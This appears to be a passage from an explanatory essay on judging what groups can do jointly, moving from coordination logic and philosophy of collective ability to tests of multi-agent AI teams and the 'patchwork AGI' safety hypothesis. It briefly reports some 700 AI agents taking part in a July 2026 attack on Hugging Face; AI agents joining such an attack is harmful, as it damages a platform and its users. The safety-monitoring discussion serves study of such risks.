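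The worst case is the right test for an outsider who might want to stop the coalition. But if Eva cancels logins only for unrelated reasons, such as a routine security check, the assessor can treat her cancellations like outages. If she cancels logins in 5% of runs, always before Cy has finished copying, the three would succeed in $0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 81\%$ of runs with no other outages, just meeting the standard.

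## Checking whether the actors can coordinate

Under Coalition Logic, Ana, Ben and Cy have the power to guarantee the summary in the one-round game with Eva because a suitable strategy profile exists, whether or not Cy would know to choose his part.

Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2007), in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, object that a working profile is enough only if the members can communicate freely and agree on it. Suppose two friends want to meet at noon, either at the station or at the cathedral, and can't contact each other. Either plan would work if both followed it, but one friend may go to the station and the other to the cathedral. A person acting alone doesn't have this problem, because she can pick either of two good plans and carry it out.

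Other logicians had noticed the difficulty. According to Ghaderi and colleagues, Wooldridge and Jennings counted a team as able if its members mutually believed that some joint plan would work, and left the members to negotiate the choice of plan beforehand. Jamroga and van der Hoek added operators for cooperation to their logic, but these require either communication or a third party who picks the plan. Game theorists have studied coordination thoroughly, but they usually need a complete description of what every player believes. An assessor rarely has one, so Ghaderi and colleagues wanted a definition that also works with partial information.

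### Discarding the worse strategies

Their definition of *joint ability* takes four steps:

1. Each agent starts with every strategy it could follow. It must know, whenever its turn comes, which action the strategy prescribes. "Dial the right number" is therefore not a strategy for someone who doesn't know the combination of the safe.
2. Each agent compares its strategies. One strategy is *at least as good* as another if the agent believes that it works in every case where the other works, whatever strategies the other agents may still be keeping. It is *better* if the reverse doesn't also hold. The agent discards every strategy for which it has a better one.
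3. The agents repeat the comparison with the strategies that are left, since each can now ignore what the others have discarded. They continue until nobody can discard anything more.
4. The agents have joint ability if *every* combination of the remaining strategies reaches the goal.

Let $K_i^n$ be the set of strategies that agent $i$ still keeps after $n$ rounds, and let $K_i$ be the set that survives all rounds. Then

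$$K_i^{n+1}=\{\sigma\in K_i^n : \text{no } \sigma'\in K_i^n \text{ is better for } i\},$$

$$\text{joint ability} \iff \text{every } (\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N)\in K_1\times\dots\times K_N \text{ works}.$$

This definition requires every profile that sensible members might end up with to reach the goal, whereas Coalition Logic requires only that some profile does. The definition also covers outsiders if we assume that they never discard any strategies, in which case the members' remaining strategies must reach the goal whatever the outsiders do.

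Joint ability, unlike capability as defined earlier, depends on what the members know. Ghaderi and colleagues prove that a team can lack joint ability even if one member has a strategy that would reach the goal whatever the others did. If she doesn't know that the strategy always works, she may choose a different one. An assessor can avoid confusing the two by reporting separately whether a working profile exists and whether the members would find it.

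### P, Q and the rain

Ghaderi and colleagues test the definition on two agents, P and Q. P acts first, and Q sees what P does before acting. Each either does a certain action or does something else, and the goal may also depend on a fact about the world. Suppose the action is raising a hand and the fact is that it is raining. P can see the weather and Q can't, but Q knows that P can. The two have made no arrangements beforehand.

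| | If it is raining | If it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal in example 2** | P raises a hand and Q doesn't | Q raises a hand and P doesn't |
| **Goal in example 3** | Q doesn't raise a hand | Q raises a hand |
| **Goal in example 4** | Q doesn't raise a hand | Q raises a hand, or neither does |

P and Q can reach the goal in example 2. P discards any option that is certain to fail, so he raises his hand when it is raining and keeps it down when it is dry. Q keeps only "do the opposite of P", because it works in every case where any other reply would work and in some where the others fail. Q can therefore tell the weather from P's hand, although nobody arranged a signal.

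The goal in example 3 looks easier. Anything that achieves the goal in example 2 also achieves this one, and P may now do as he likes. But P's freedom means that his raised hand could stand for rain or for dry weather:

| | Q does the opposite of P | Q copies P |
|---|---|---|
| **P raises a hand only in the rain** | works | fails |
| **P raises a hand only when it is dry** | fails | works |

Each of P's strategies works with one of Q's replies, so he has no reason to discard either. Q can't discard either reply, for the same reason. She can't even rule out ignoring P and guessing. Two of the four combinations in the table fail, so P and Q lack joint ability. They would have it if Q could see the weather too, because then she wouldn't need P's help.

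Reaching the harder goal of example 2 would also achieve the easier one, but so would reaching its mirror image, in which P raises his hand only when it is dry and Q copies him. To coordinate this way, they would have to agree on which of the two to aim for, and they have no way of doing so.

In example 4 the goal is easier still, and joint ability returns. Suppose both know that Q doesn't know what the weather is. If it is dry, P is certain to succeed by keeping his hand down, so he discards raising it. If Q sees P's hand down, she does best to keep hers down too, since that works in either weather. In the second round, Q reasons that P would raise his hand only in the rain, so she should keep hers down then too. P sees that keeping his hand down is now safe in any weather, so both keep their hands down and succeed.

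Loosening a goal can therefore remove joint ability or restore it. A single agent that can reach a strict goal can also reach any looser version of it, but a team that has to coordinate may not be able to. An assessor who has shown that a team can do a strictly specified task shouldn't assume that it can do a looser version.

### When a true belief is not enough

In example 2, Q *knows* that P knows whether it is raining. A true belief would not be enough. Suppose it is raining and P knows it, but Q wrongly believes that it is dry and that P believes so too. Q then correctly believes that P is right about the weather, but she is mistaken about what he thinks.

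She therefore expects P to keep his hand down, and she plans to raise hers. "Do the opposite of P" and "raise a hand whatever P does" look equally good to her, because they differ only if P raises his hand, and she is sure he won't. So she could follow the second strategy, in which case both raise their hands in the rain and miss the goal.

Ghaderi and colleagues offer two remedies. We can assume that nobody has false beliefs or, more weakly, that Q is right about what P believes. They adopt the second because it allows for mistakes about other matters. Some false beliefs are harmless. If the goal were that P raises a hand and Q doesn't, whatever the weather, P and Q could reach it even if one of them were wrong about the rain.

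### How an extra option can get in the way

*On Joint Ability in the Presence of Sensing*, a later paper by Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, shows that a team can also lose its joint ability by knowing more. It describes a safe with two locks, A and B, and two buttons on each. Someone has to press the right button for A and later the right one for B, and a wrong press sets off an alarm. Two agents, P and Q, take turns, P first, and the safe must open on exactly the fourth turn. Instead of pressing a button, an agent can use its turn to look up the right button for one lock. Neither agent can see what the other does.

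If P can only operate lock A and Q only lock B, they have joint ability, whatever they know at the start. Now let both operate either lock, and suppose that Q knows both combinations, P knows neither, and both are aware of this. Q could then open the safe without P's help, as long as P doesn't interfere:

| | Q looks up B, then presses for B | Q presses for A, then for B |
|---|---|---|
| **P looks up A, then presses for A** | opens | fails |
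| **P looks up A twice** | fails | opens |

In the top right-hand cell, P presses a button for lock A after Q has done so, which sets off the alarm. In the bottom left-hand cell, nobody presses a button for lock A. Neither agent can discard either of its strategies, so they lack joint ability.

In models that only add up what members bring, more knowledge and more options never hurt. But here the pair would do better if someone forbade Q to touch lock A. That is presumably one reason teams assign roles even when several members could do the same job.

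### Ana and Ben number the records

The verdicts on the hospital summary so far all rest on the assumption that Ana and Ben keep the records in the same order. Suppose now that they work in different buildings, each with an identical copy of the records. Ben translates the text of each record, and Ana takes down the measurements, which are in numerals she can read. Each of them numbers the records from 1 to 200. Just before the deadline, a program puts Ben's row 1 next to Ana's row 1, and so on.

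Every record carries a different date, so they could number the oldest first or the newest first. Both orders are equally good:

| | Ben: oldest first | Ben: newest first |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: oldest first** | summary | no summary |
| **Ana: newest first** | no summary | summary |

If they choose different orders, Ben's record 1 is Ana's record 200, his record 2 is her record 199, and no rows match. Neither of them can discard an order, so without communication or a prior convention they lack joint ability, even though their skills, computing time and Cy's archive access haven't changed. If each picks an order at random, they choose the same one half the time, which reduces the success rate from about 86% to 43% when the archive is open and Eva doesn't interfere.

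One message is enough to fix this. Suppose Ben numbers his records first and can then tell Ana which order he used. Ghaderi and colleagues treat such a message like an observation, from which the recipient learns a fact. Ana discards every strategy that ignores the message. Ben can work out that she will, so in the next round he discards the strategies in which he says nothing. Every remaining combination of strategies works, so Ana and Ben have joint ability as soon as Ben is able to send the message, even before he sends it.

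The message helps because Ana already knows what the words "oldest first" mean. If Ben could only flash a lamp at her window, she could read the signal either way, and he would be in P's position in example 3. Language is a convention, so a message can settle a new convention only among people who already share one.

Ghaderi and colleagues leave conventions for future work, and their logic has no probabilities. It therefore treats two orders as equally open even if nearly everyone would choose the same one. To meet the hospital's 80% standard, Ana and Ben need to match in about 94% of runs. If 97 out of 100 people number the oldest first by habit, two such people match in

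$$0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 94\%$$

of runs, which is just enough. At 96 out of 100 they would fall short. A message that gets through only nine times in ten would also be enough, because they would still match by luck in half of the remaining runs.

### Can strangers do what a team could do?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about people who have never met, mostly because it bears on blame. If people can be obliged to do only what they are able to do, strangers who fail to help someone are at fault only if they could have helped. Suppose a car has rolled onto a cyclist, lifting the car takes four people, and six passers-by are standing around it. A rescue team of six could lift the car, but philosophers disagree about whether these six strangers can.

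Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act as a group. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, discusses a version of her example in which a bully attacks someone in a subway car. The bully is stronger than any one passenger, but two together could stop him. Held allows that in some cases nobody is responsible for failing to do what an organised group should have done, but everybody is responsible for not forming such a group.

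Held also claims that if the collection is responsible, every member is, though perhaps to different degrees. Schmid replies with the example of a passenger who calls on everyone to help, only for the others to look away. It seems wrong to blame her, because she did all she could, yet she belongs to the collection that failed to act. If the others understood her, they were probably capable of acting together but unwilling, whereas if they didn't understand her, they may not have been capable of doing so in time.

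Holly Lawford-Smith denies that unorganised groups can do anything. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Joint Abilities* (Albertzart 2025), she writes that such groups have no obligations "because there is nothing that they could do". This kind of denial is based on the idea that acting requires an agent who controls what happens, and six strangers have no way of deciding as one. Albertzart likewise argues that an ability is something an agent can choose to use, and that a plurality of agents is not itself an agent.

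The denial may apply only to the group as something separate from its members. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, had earlier explained how to determine what a collective can do. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *The limits of joint duties*, lists that paper among those arguing that individuals in some unstructured groups may be able to act jointly. Perhaps the six people can lift the car together even though there is no separate group that can.

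In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins defends the opposite view, that unorganised groups do have abilities. Thousands of walkers may clear a path through a forest over many years without any plan. No walker could have made the path alone, and unlike the effects of a volcano, it results from intentional actions. Collins says such a group can produce an outcome if each member can do a part in some pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it. But she thinks these groups can't have obligations, because they can't make decisions.

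By this definition the six can lift the car, and humanity can arrange for everyone who is able to touch their nose to do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. Collins welcomes this result because it stops people from claiming they can't do something when they are merely unwilling. But her definition also implies that Ana and Ben can number the records the same way without exchanging a message, since each is able to number the oldest first. Both are willing, but they would still fail half the time. Like Coalition Logic, the definition requires only that a good pattern exists, not that anyone would find it.

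Some philosophers suggest that strangers can make up for the lack of a decision procedure by thinking as a group. *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation* proposes that each member can take the group's point of view and deliberate about what the group should do. This could well bring the passers-by to the car. It doesn't help Ana and Ben, because they would only conclude that they should number the records alike, and either order fits that conclusion.

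### One pattern or several

Felix Pinkert's account comes closest to the logicians'. In his view, agents can jointly do something immediately if exactly one pattern of actions for doing it is salient and each relevant member believes her own part is needed. Ana and Ben fail this test because two patterns are equally salient.

Collins finds it strange that having several ways to produce an outcome should count against the ability to produce it. She also objects to the requirement about beliefs, because people who buy milk help to standardise its price without thinking about it. Her first objection is right about the car. Any four of the six people could lift it, which makes 15 possible groups, and extra people only make it easier. But the objection doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, whose only problem is that there is a second pattern.

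The definition by Ghaderi and colleagues handles both cases. For each passer-by, lifting is never worse than standing back, so all six discard standing back and lift. It doesn't matter that any of 15 groups of four would have been enough, because several patterns are harmless as long as every mixture of them works. Pinkert's condition seems too strict because it rules out such cases along with the dangerous ones.

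Schwenkenbecher's condition is looser. Two agents have a joint ability if each can do a part, the parts together produce the result, both parts can happen, and the agents are "in principle" capable of combining them intentionally. Ana and Ben meet this condition if a phone call would settle the order, perhaps even on a day when the phones aren't working. Collins thinks the condition is still too strict, because some outcomes occur only if nobody intends to combine the parts.

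Albertzart thinks that both Schwenkenbecher's and Collins's conditions are too loose. A large enough crowd of hopeless darts players will almost certainly hit the bullseye at least once, but she denies that this is an ability, since any hit is just luck. If each player has a 1 in 50 chance, 200 players throwing once each will hit it about 98% of the time. Someone who needs one dart in the bullseye can therefore rely on the crowd, though Albertzart may be right that it deserves no credit. Similarly, a mathematician can rely on a model that only sometimes finds a proof if it has many tries.

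Seumas Miller reserves "joint ability" for actions that no individual in the group can perform alone. Albertzart objects with the case of Adam and Bertrand, who carry a heavy table together. After a good night's sleep Adam could carry it alone, so on Miller's usage the pair would lose their joint ability whenever Adam slept well. That does sound odd, but Miller's restriction picks out the cases where a group can do more than its members, which are usually the ones an assessor cares about. An assessor can easily record both whether the pair can carry the table and whether either man can do it alone.

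Albertzart proposes that joint ability is a relation between individuals. Each passer-by may have the ability to lift the car *with these others*, but only if the others are able and willing to do their part. This fits the way people talk about dancing partners. The willingness condition is awkward, though, because if two people could lift a beam together and both refuse, neither has the ability to lift it with the other, so each can excuse himself by pointing to the other's refusal.

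Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, answers that excuse in the case of obligations. A member may stay out only if she reasonably doubts that the others will do their part and is also ready to act if they do. Someone who has refused outright isn't ready to act. For questions of capability, it is simpler to leave willingness out, as in the earlier sections.

### "Can now" and "can become able to"

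Part of the disagreement is about timing. Someone who doesn't know a long poem can't recite it now but can learn it. Albertzart, following Barbara Vetter, calls this an *iterated ability*, an ability to bring about a further ability. Albertzart thinks many claims about what "we" can do describe iterated abilities. Well-off people in industrial countries can't act jointly against climate change, but smaller groups of them could help build an organisation that could act.

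The second clause of Pinkert's definition covers such cases. Agents who are not jointly able to do something immediately may still count as able to do it later if they can first do something together that makes them able, and if they realise this. Held's strangers, who ought to organise themselves into a group, are in the same position.

The deadline in the stated action usually settles which kind of "can" is relevant, as it does with resources that an actor can still obtain in time. Suppose the six passers-by have to lift the car at the same moment, and someone needs twenty seconds to give each person a place and count to three. If the action is to free the cyclist within five minutes, organising is its first step, and the six are capable of the action now. If the cyclist has only ten seconds, they aren't, although they could become able to lift the car soon afterwards. Similarly, Ana and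 Ben are capable of numbering the records the same way by tomorrow if Ben can reach Ana before she starts.

Organising has its own requirements, such as a shared language, a way to reach people and enough time. It can also recreate the original problem. If two passers-by shout different instructions, the others have to choose whom to follow. If Ana and Ben both number their records first and then write to each other, their messages may cross, and each may renumber to suit the other, so their numbering still wouldn't match. Organising has to start with a step that works whatever the others are doing, such as a single call before anyone has begun.

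## Testing whether several AI agents can do more than one

Groups of AI agents are easier to test than groups of people. A tester can run the same agents on the same task many times, together or apart, and wipe their memory between runs, whereas Ana, Ben and Cy would remember the records after the first day.

### What to compare the team with

Suppose the hospital replaces the three of them with three AI agents that all run on the same language model. Only one agent can open the archive, and each has its predecessor's share of the processor-hours. A fair test compares the team with three alternatives. These results are invented, except that the team's 86 is the figure worked out earlier for the people:

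| Condition | Correct summaries in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| The three agents together | 86 |
| The best member alone, with its own tools and budget | 0 |
| One agent with all the team's tools and all 11 processor-hours | 84 |
| The three agents without communication | 0 |

The team meets the 80% standard, no member does so alone, and the members have to exchange something to succeed. But one agent does about as well as the team when it has the archive login and all the hours. The hospital therefore needs three agents only because it has divided its resources among them. If that one agent had scored 10 instead of 84, the team's success would be due to something else, such as one agent checking another's work.

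The comparison with one well-equipped agent is easy to get wrong. The single agent's tools can't include the other agents, because together they would be a team again. It also has to be able to use the larger budget, for example by checking its work or starting over, since extra hours don't help an agent that stops after its first answer.

A team member can also score highest by luck. If five equally good agents each have a 50% chance of success at each of 20 tasks, the highest of their five scores will average about 63%. The tester should therefore pick the best member on one set of tasks and compare it with the team on another.

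A team that passes may be larger than it needs to be. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends looking at the effect of one extra agent. Assessors find a minimal coalition the same way. METR reports that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents took part in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the attack may have been possible with fewer.

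### Five agents that each succeed 30% of the time

Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. If five such agents work separately and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.7^5\approx 83\% .$$

Suppose an agent solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. If five such agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, so the group meets an 80% standard that each agent fails with a single attempt. But one agent that makes five independent attempts also reaches 83%, so the gain comes from the number of attempts and involves no joint capability. If five agents discuss the problem and succeed 60% of the time, they double the score of a single attempt but do worse than five agents that never communicate.

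As with the extra readers of Tamil, the gain disappears if nobody can recognise a correct answer, or if the agents all fail at the same problems, as copies of one model may. A majority vote, which helped the readers, may do worse than a single agent here, because three or more of the five are right only about 16% of the time. (If the wrong answers all differ from one another, two matching right answers may be enough to win.)

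### Replacing a team with one agent

In many agent teams, a single language model plays several roles, such as writer and critic, by following a different prompt for each. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, turned three such teams into single agents. One team solved school mathematics problems. Its first agent broke the problem into steps, a second did the calculations and a third checked them. Li rewrote these roles as *skills*, instructions much like the skill files described earlier, and had one agent carry out all three in a single request. Of the other two teams, one wrote programs and the other answered questions that require combining several facts. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

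| Tasks | Team's accuracy | Single agent's accuracy | Team's tokens | Single agent's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
| Programming (valid syntax only) | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
| Combining facts | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

On average, the single agents used 54% fewer tokens (words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) than the teams and took about half as long, mainly because a team has to send the task and the earlier work to each new agent.

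Accuracy hardly changed, but the tests weren't demanding. A program could pass the programming test and still compute the wrong thing, so the two scores of 100% are weak evidence. The comparison also didn't include an agent without roles or skills, so it can't show whether dividing the work into roles helped.

Li argues that a single agent can reproduce a team exactly only if the members can take turns without losing information, see the same history, have no private information and use the same model. It also cannot do so if the members have opposed aims, as in a debate, or have to produce independent answers.

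To reproduce a team exactly, a single agent has to give every possible answer with the same probability as the team. An agent that can't do this may still be able to do the task. For example, a model can't write five independent answers within one request, because the earlier answers are part of its input when it writes the later ones. But a tester can get independent answers from the same model by sending five separate requests. Private information is an obstacle only if nobody is able or allowed to share it with the single agent. Different models are a better reason to keep a team, since one may have an ability that the others lack.

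A single agent also has to choose the right skill for each step, which gets harder as the number of skills grows. In Li's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly more than 90% of the time from up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from 200. Similar skills caused many of the errors. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly different skills, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points when the 20 skills were ten pairs of similar ones. A single agent can therefore probably replace a team of three specialists much more easily than a team of 200, although sorting the skills into categories may help it choose.

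### The same agents organised in different ways

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first kind, the members work separately and the system combines their answers. In the second, a coordinator directs the members. In the third, the members discuss the task with each other, and the fourth has both a coordinator and discussion. The table gives average success rates for three of the five arrangements. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes the paper reports.

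| Tasks | Single agent | Team without communication | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |

Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results differed greatly from task to task. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better at financial analysis, where one agent can study regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. But teams that never communicated also did 57% better, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on communication.

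Every kind of team did badly at planning. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A team with a coordinator had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. But looking up the recipe takes no time, and every agent can see the inventory. The agents' messages used up tokens that could have been used for the task.

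It isn't clear that the single agents had the same total budget as the teams. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of tokens, but they also report that a single agent had about three times as many successes per token as a team with a coordinator, at nearly the same success rate. These statements can't both be true. If the teams used more tokens, their failures are even stronger evidence against them, but part of their gain in financial analysis may come from the extra tokens.

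The teams without communication don't test the 83% calculation either. The system joins their answers without choosing the best one, so a right answer may get lost among wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a plausible rule of thumb, since a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but it has exceptions in both directions. On office tasks, teams whose members discussed the work scored 66.4%, compared with 62.9% for a single agent. On command-line tasks, teams with a coordinator did worse than a single agent, even though the single agent succeeded only about a third of the time. The command-line and software results are less certain because each model attempted only 20 tasks in each arrangement.

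Most importantly, nearly all of these teams consisted of copies of one model with the same tools. No member had an ability or a resource that the others lacked, so the study measures how dividing up work helps or hurts, not the effect of combining different abilities, such as Ben's Tamil and Ana's statistics. In a small trial on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, while mixed teams that discussed the task scored 2 points higher.

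*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in web development, total token use kept rising as teams grew, although tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight. These figures don't show how many agents the work needed.

### When each agent has part of the information

Copies of one model can still differ in what they know if each receives different information. Psychologists study this situation in people with *hidden-profile* tasks. Everyone in a group knows some facts that favour a wrong answer, and each member also has private facts that together point to the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language-model agents. (This is Yuxuan Li, not the Li who studied skills.)

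In one task, four agents have to choose a safe place. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that North Hill has a driveway and some walking trails, which a mudslide has blocked. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge. The third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together these rule out the tunnel. The right choice is North Hill, but no agent knows enough to work that out alone.

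Before discussion, agents from 15 models chose correctly between 8% and 22% of the time, depending on the model. Discussion raised the average to 30.1%, but a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in a group and 98.1% alone with all the facts.

The size of the gap depends partly on how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. They had GPT-4.1 generate 200 tasks and kept the 57 that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with only one agent's share. These tasks are good for detecting a failure to share information, but they aren't a sample of ordinary work. People also find them hard. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5% and GPT-4.1's from 0.8% to 23.3%.

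To find out whether the agents fail to share the facts or fail to use them, Li and colleagues changed the rules of the discussion on 18 tasks:

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| A short protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

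The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that they didn't mention them. Weaker groups tended to quickly agree on the option that the shared facts favoured. Under the protocol, each agent spends two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option may be wrong. It then sums up the strongest evidence and votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

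This is the difference between having a working strategy profile and finding it. Every agent can reveal all its facts, and the groups nearly always succeed when all their agents do, so they have the joint capability. But they rarely use it in free discussion. A low score there is therefore poor evidence that a team lacks a capability, and a tester should try several protocols before deciding.

The tester should also try different ways of organizing the agents on the model being tested, because their effects can vary by model. In another experiment, telling one of four agents to disagree with the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

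Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than 1 point in groups of seven. However, groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, and groups of six did better than groups of five. Differences between the tasks may explain as much of the result as the number of agents does.

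Later work looks for ways to make agents share more information. *BASIS* (2026) describes an experiment on the same 65 tasks that changes only one thing, adding an instruction to consider what the other agents may know or lack. *Consilience* (2026) argues for controlling the discussion while it is under way, by deciding when to ask for missing evidence, challenge a claim or stop. HiddenBench and the study by Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may share information more readily.

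### Working out what a partner can do

A tester can run each agent alone to see what it can do. In *ad hoc teamwork*, where agents cooperate without prior arrangement, an agent usually can't test an unfamiliar partner this way and has to judge the partner's abilities from its behaviour. If a household robot's new partner never carries bulky objects, for example, the partner may be unable to lift them or may prefer to leave them to the robot.

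Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, describe the partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as being able to pick things up in the kitchen. After watching the partner do a task, the robot estimates the list as follows:

1. It draws 500 possible lists at random.
2. For each list, it plans how the two of them would do the task if the list were correct.
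3. It keeps the lists whose plans are close enough to what actually happened.
4. For each capability $i$, it calculates

$$\theta_i=\frac{\text{number of kept lists that include capability } i}{\text{number of kept lists}}$$

and concludes that the partner has the capability if $\theta_i$ is above one half.

The robot adds the kept lists from each new task to the earlier ones. After five tasks, its estimates were almost entirely right in a simulated household with 20 capabilities, but nearly a fifth were still wrong in a simulated kitchen with ten. In the kitchen, the robot gave its partner fewer impossible jobs, but with two of the three types of partner, their plans clashed about as often as before. There were many equally good ways to prepare a dish, and the robot couldn't work out which one its partner would choose just from knowing what the partner could do. Ana and Ben had the same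 trouble with the order of the records.

The method was less accurate with people. Fifteen participants each played the kitchen game 15 times, with different actions barred in different games. The method got between 46% and 75% of their capabilities wrong, depending on which actions were barred, because people rarely followed the single plan it predicted. Tisnikar and colleagues then had the method compare each person's behaviour with up to 50 different plans for every list, and keep the list if any plan came close. The error rate fell to between 27% and 39%.

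That is a clear improvement, but the estimates are still of little use. In a third of the games, the participant couldn't handle any of the three vegetables and so lacked three of the ten capabilities. For those games, assuming that the participant could do everything would have given an error rate of 30%, and the improved method's error rate was 29%.

Even an accurate list may not show whether the partner lacks an ability or a resource. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *Learning of Agent Capability Models with Applications in Multi-agent Planning*, give the example of a courier who may fail to deliver a parcel because he isn't strong enough, has forgotten his trolley or has no money to rent one. The manager may see only the situation at the start and the result at the end. Their method can still learn from this, by counting successes and failures separately for each starting situation. If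 the manager begins with no opinion, then after $s$ successes and $t$ failures the estimated chance of success is

$$\frac{s+1}{s+t+2}.$$

Suppose the courier delivers 9 of 10 parcels when he has a trolley and 3 of 10 when he doesn't. His estimated chances of delivering a parcel are then about 83% with a trolley and 33% without one, and the manager can make deliveries more likely by having a robot put a trolley in the van every morning.

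### Could general capability appear first in a group?

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform, may first appear as a *patchwork* of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. When an agent couldn't do part of a task, it would pass that part to another with the right skills or tools.

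They give several reasons for taking this possibility seriously. Individual models are good at some hard problems and bad at some easy ones, so their strengths may complement each other. For most jobs, a cheap specialist is better value than the most capable general model, so companies have a reason to keep producing specialists. Common protocols are making it easier for agents to find and use one another. AI agents can also exchange information faster than people, and copies of one model may have fewer conflicting aims.

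Tomašev and colleagues say that a group of agents writing a financial report has a capability that no member has. One agent coordinates, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. But the members seem to differ mostly in their tools, so a single agent with a search engine, a document reader and somewhere to run code might well write the report alone.

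The experiments give the hypothesis some support. Kim and colleagues' teams gained most in financial analysis. On HiddenBench, a short protocol raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 80%, which shows that a small change in organisation can make a large difference. This fits a warning by Tomašev and colleagues that a better way of assigning tasks could suddenly make a network of agents much more capable.

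Other results count against the hypothesis. On most of Kim and colleagues' tasks, teams did no better than one agent or only slightly better, and in HiddenBench one agent with all the facts did far better than a group. The hypothesis also says that a group will reach AGI before a single model does, and single models have been improving fast. In late 2025, Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months later, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Better models also make better team members, but if teams gain less as their members get stronger, a single model becomes more likely to reach AGI first.

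None of these experiments tests the hypothesis directly, because they used small groups, mostly of identical models, whereas Tomašev and colleagues have in mind a large economy of agents with different specialties. For now the case for a patchwork AGI rests mainly on argument. Such a system seems plausible enough to watch for, particularly because tests of individual agents would miss it.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. What this would show depends on which tools each agent has when it works alone. If it has only its own, a developer could create such tasks by dividing one agent's tools among four, and the network would be no more capable than the original agent. Comparing the network with one agent that has all the tools would reveal this. That comparison may not matter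 much for preventing harm, though, because a network that can do something dangerous is dangerous even if one well-equipped agent could do the same.
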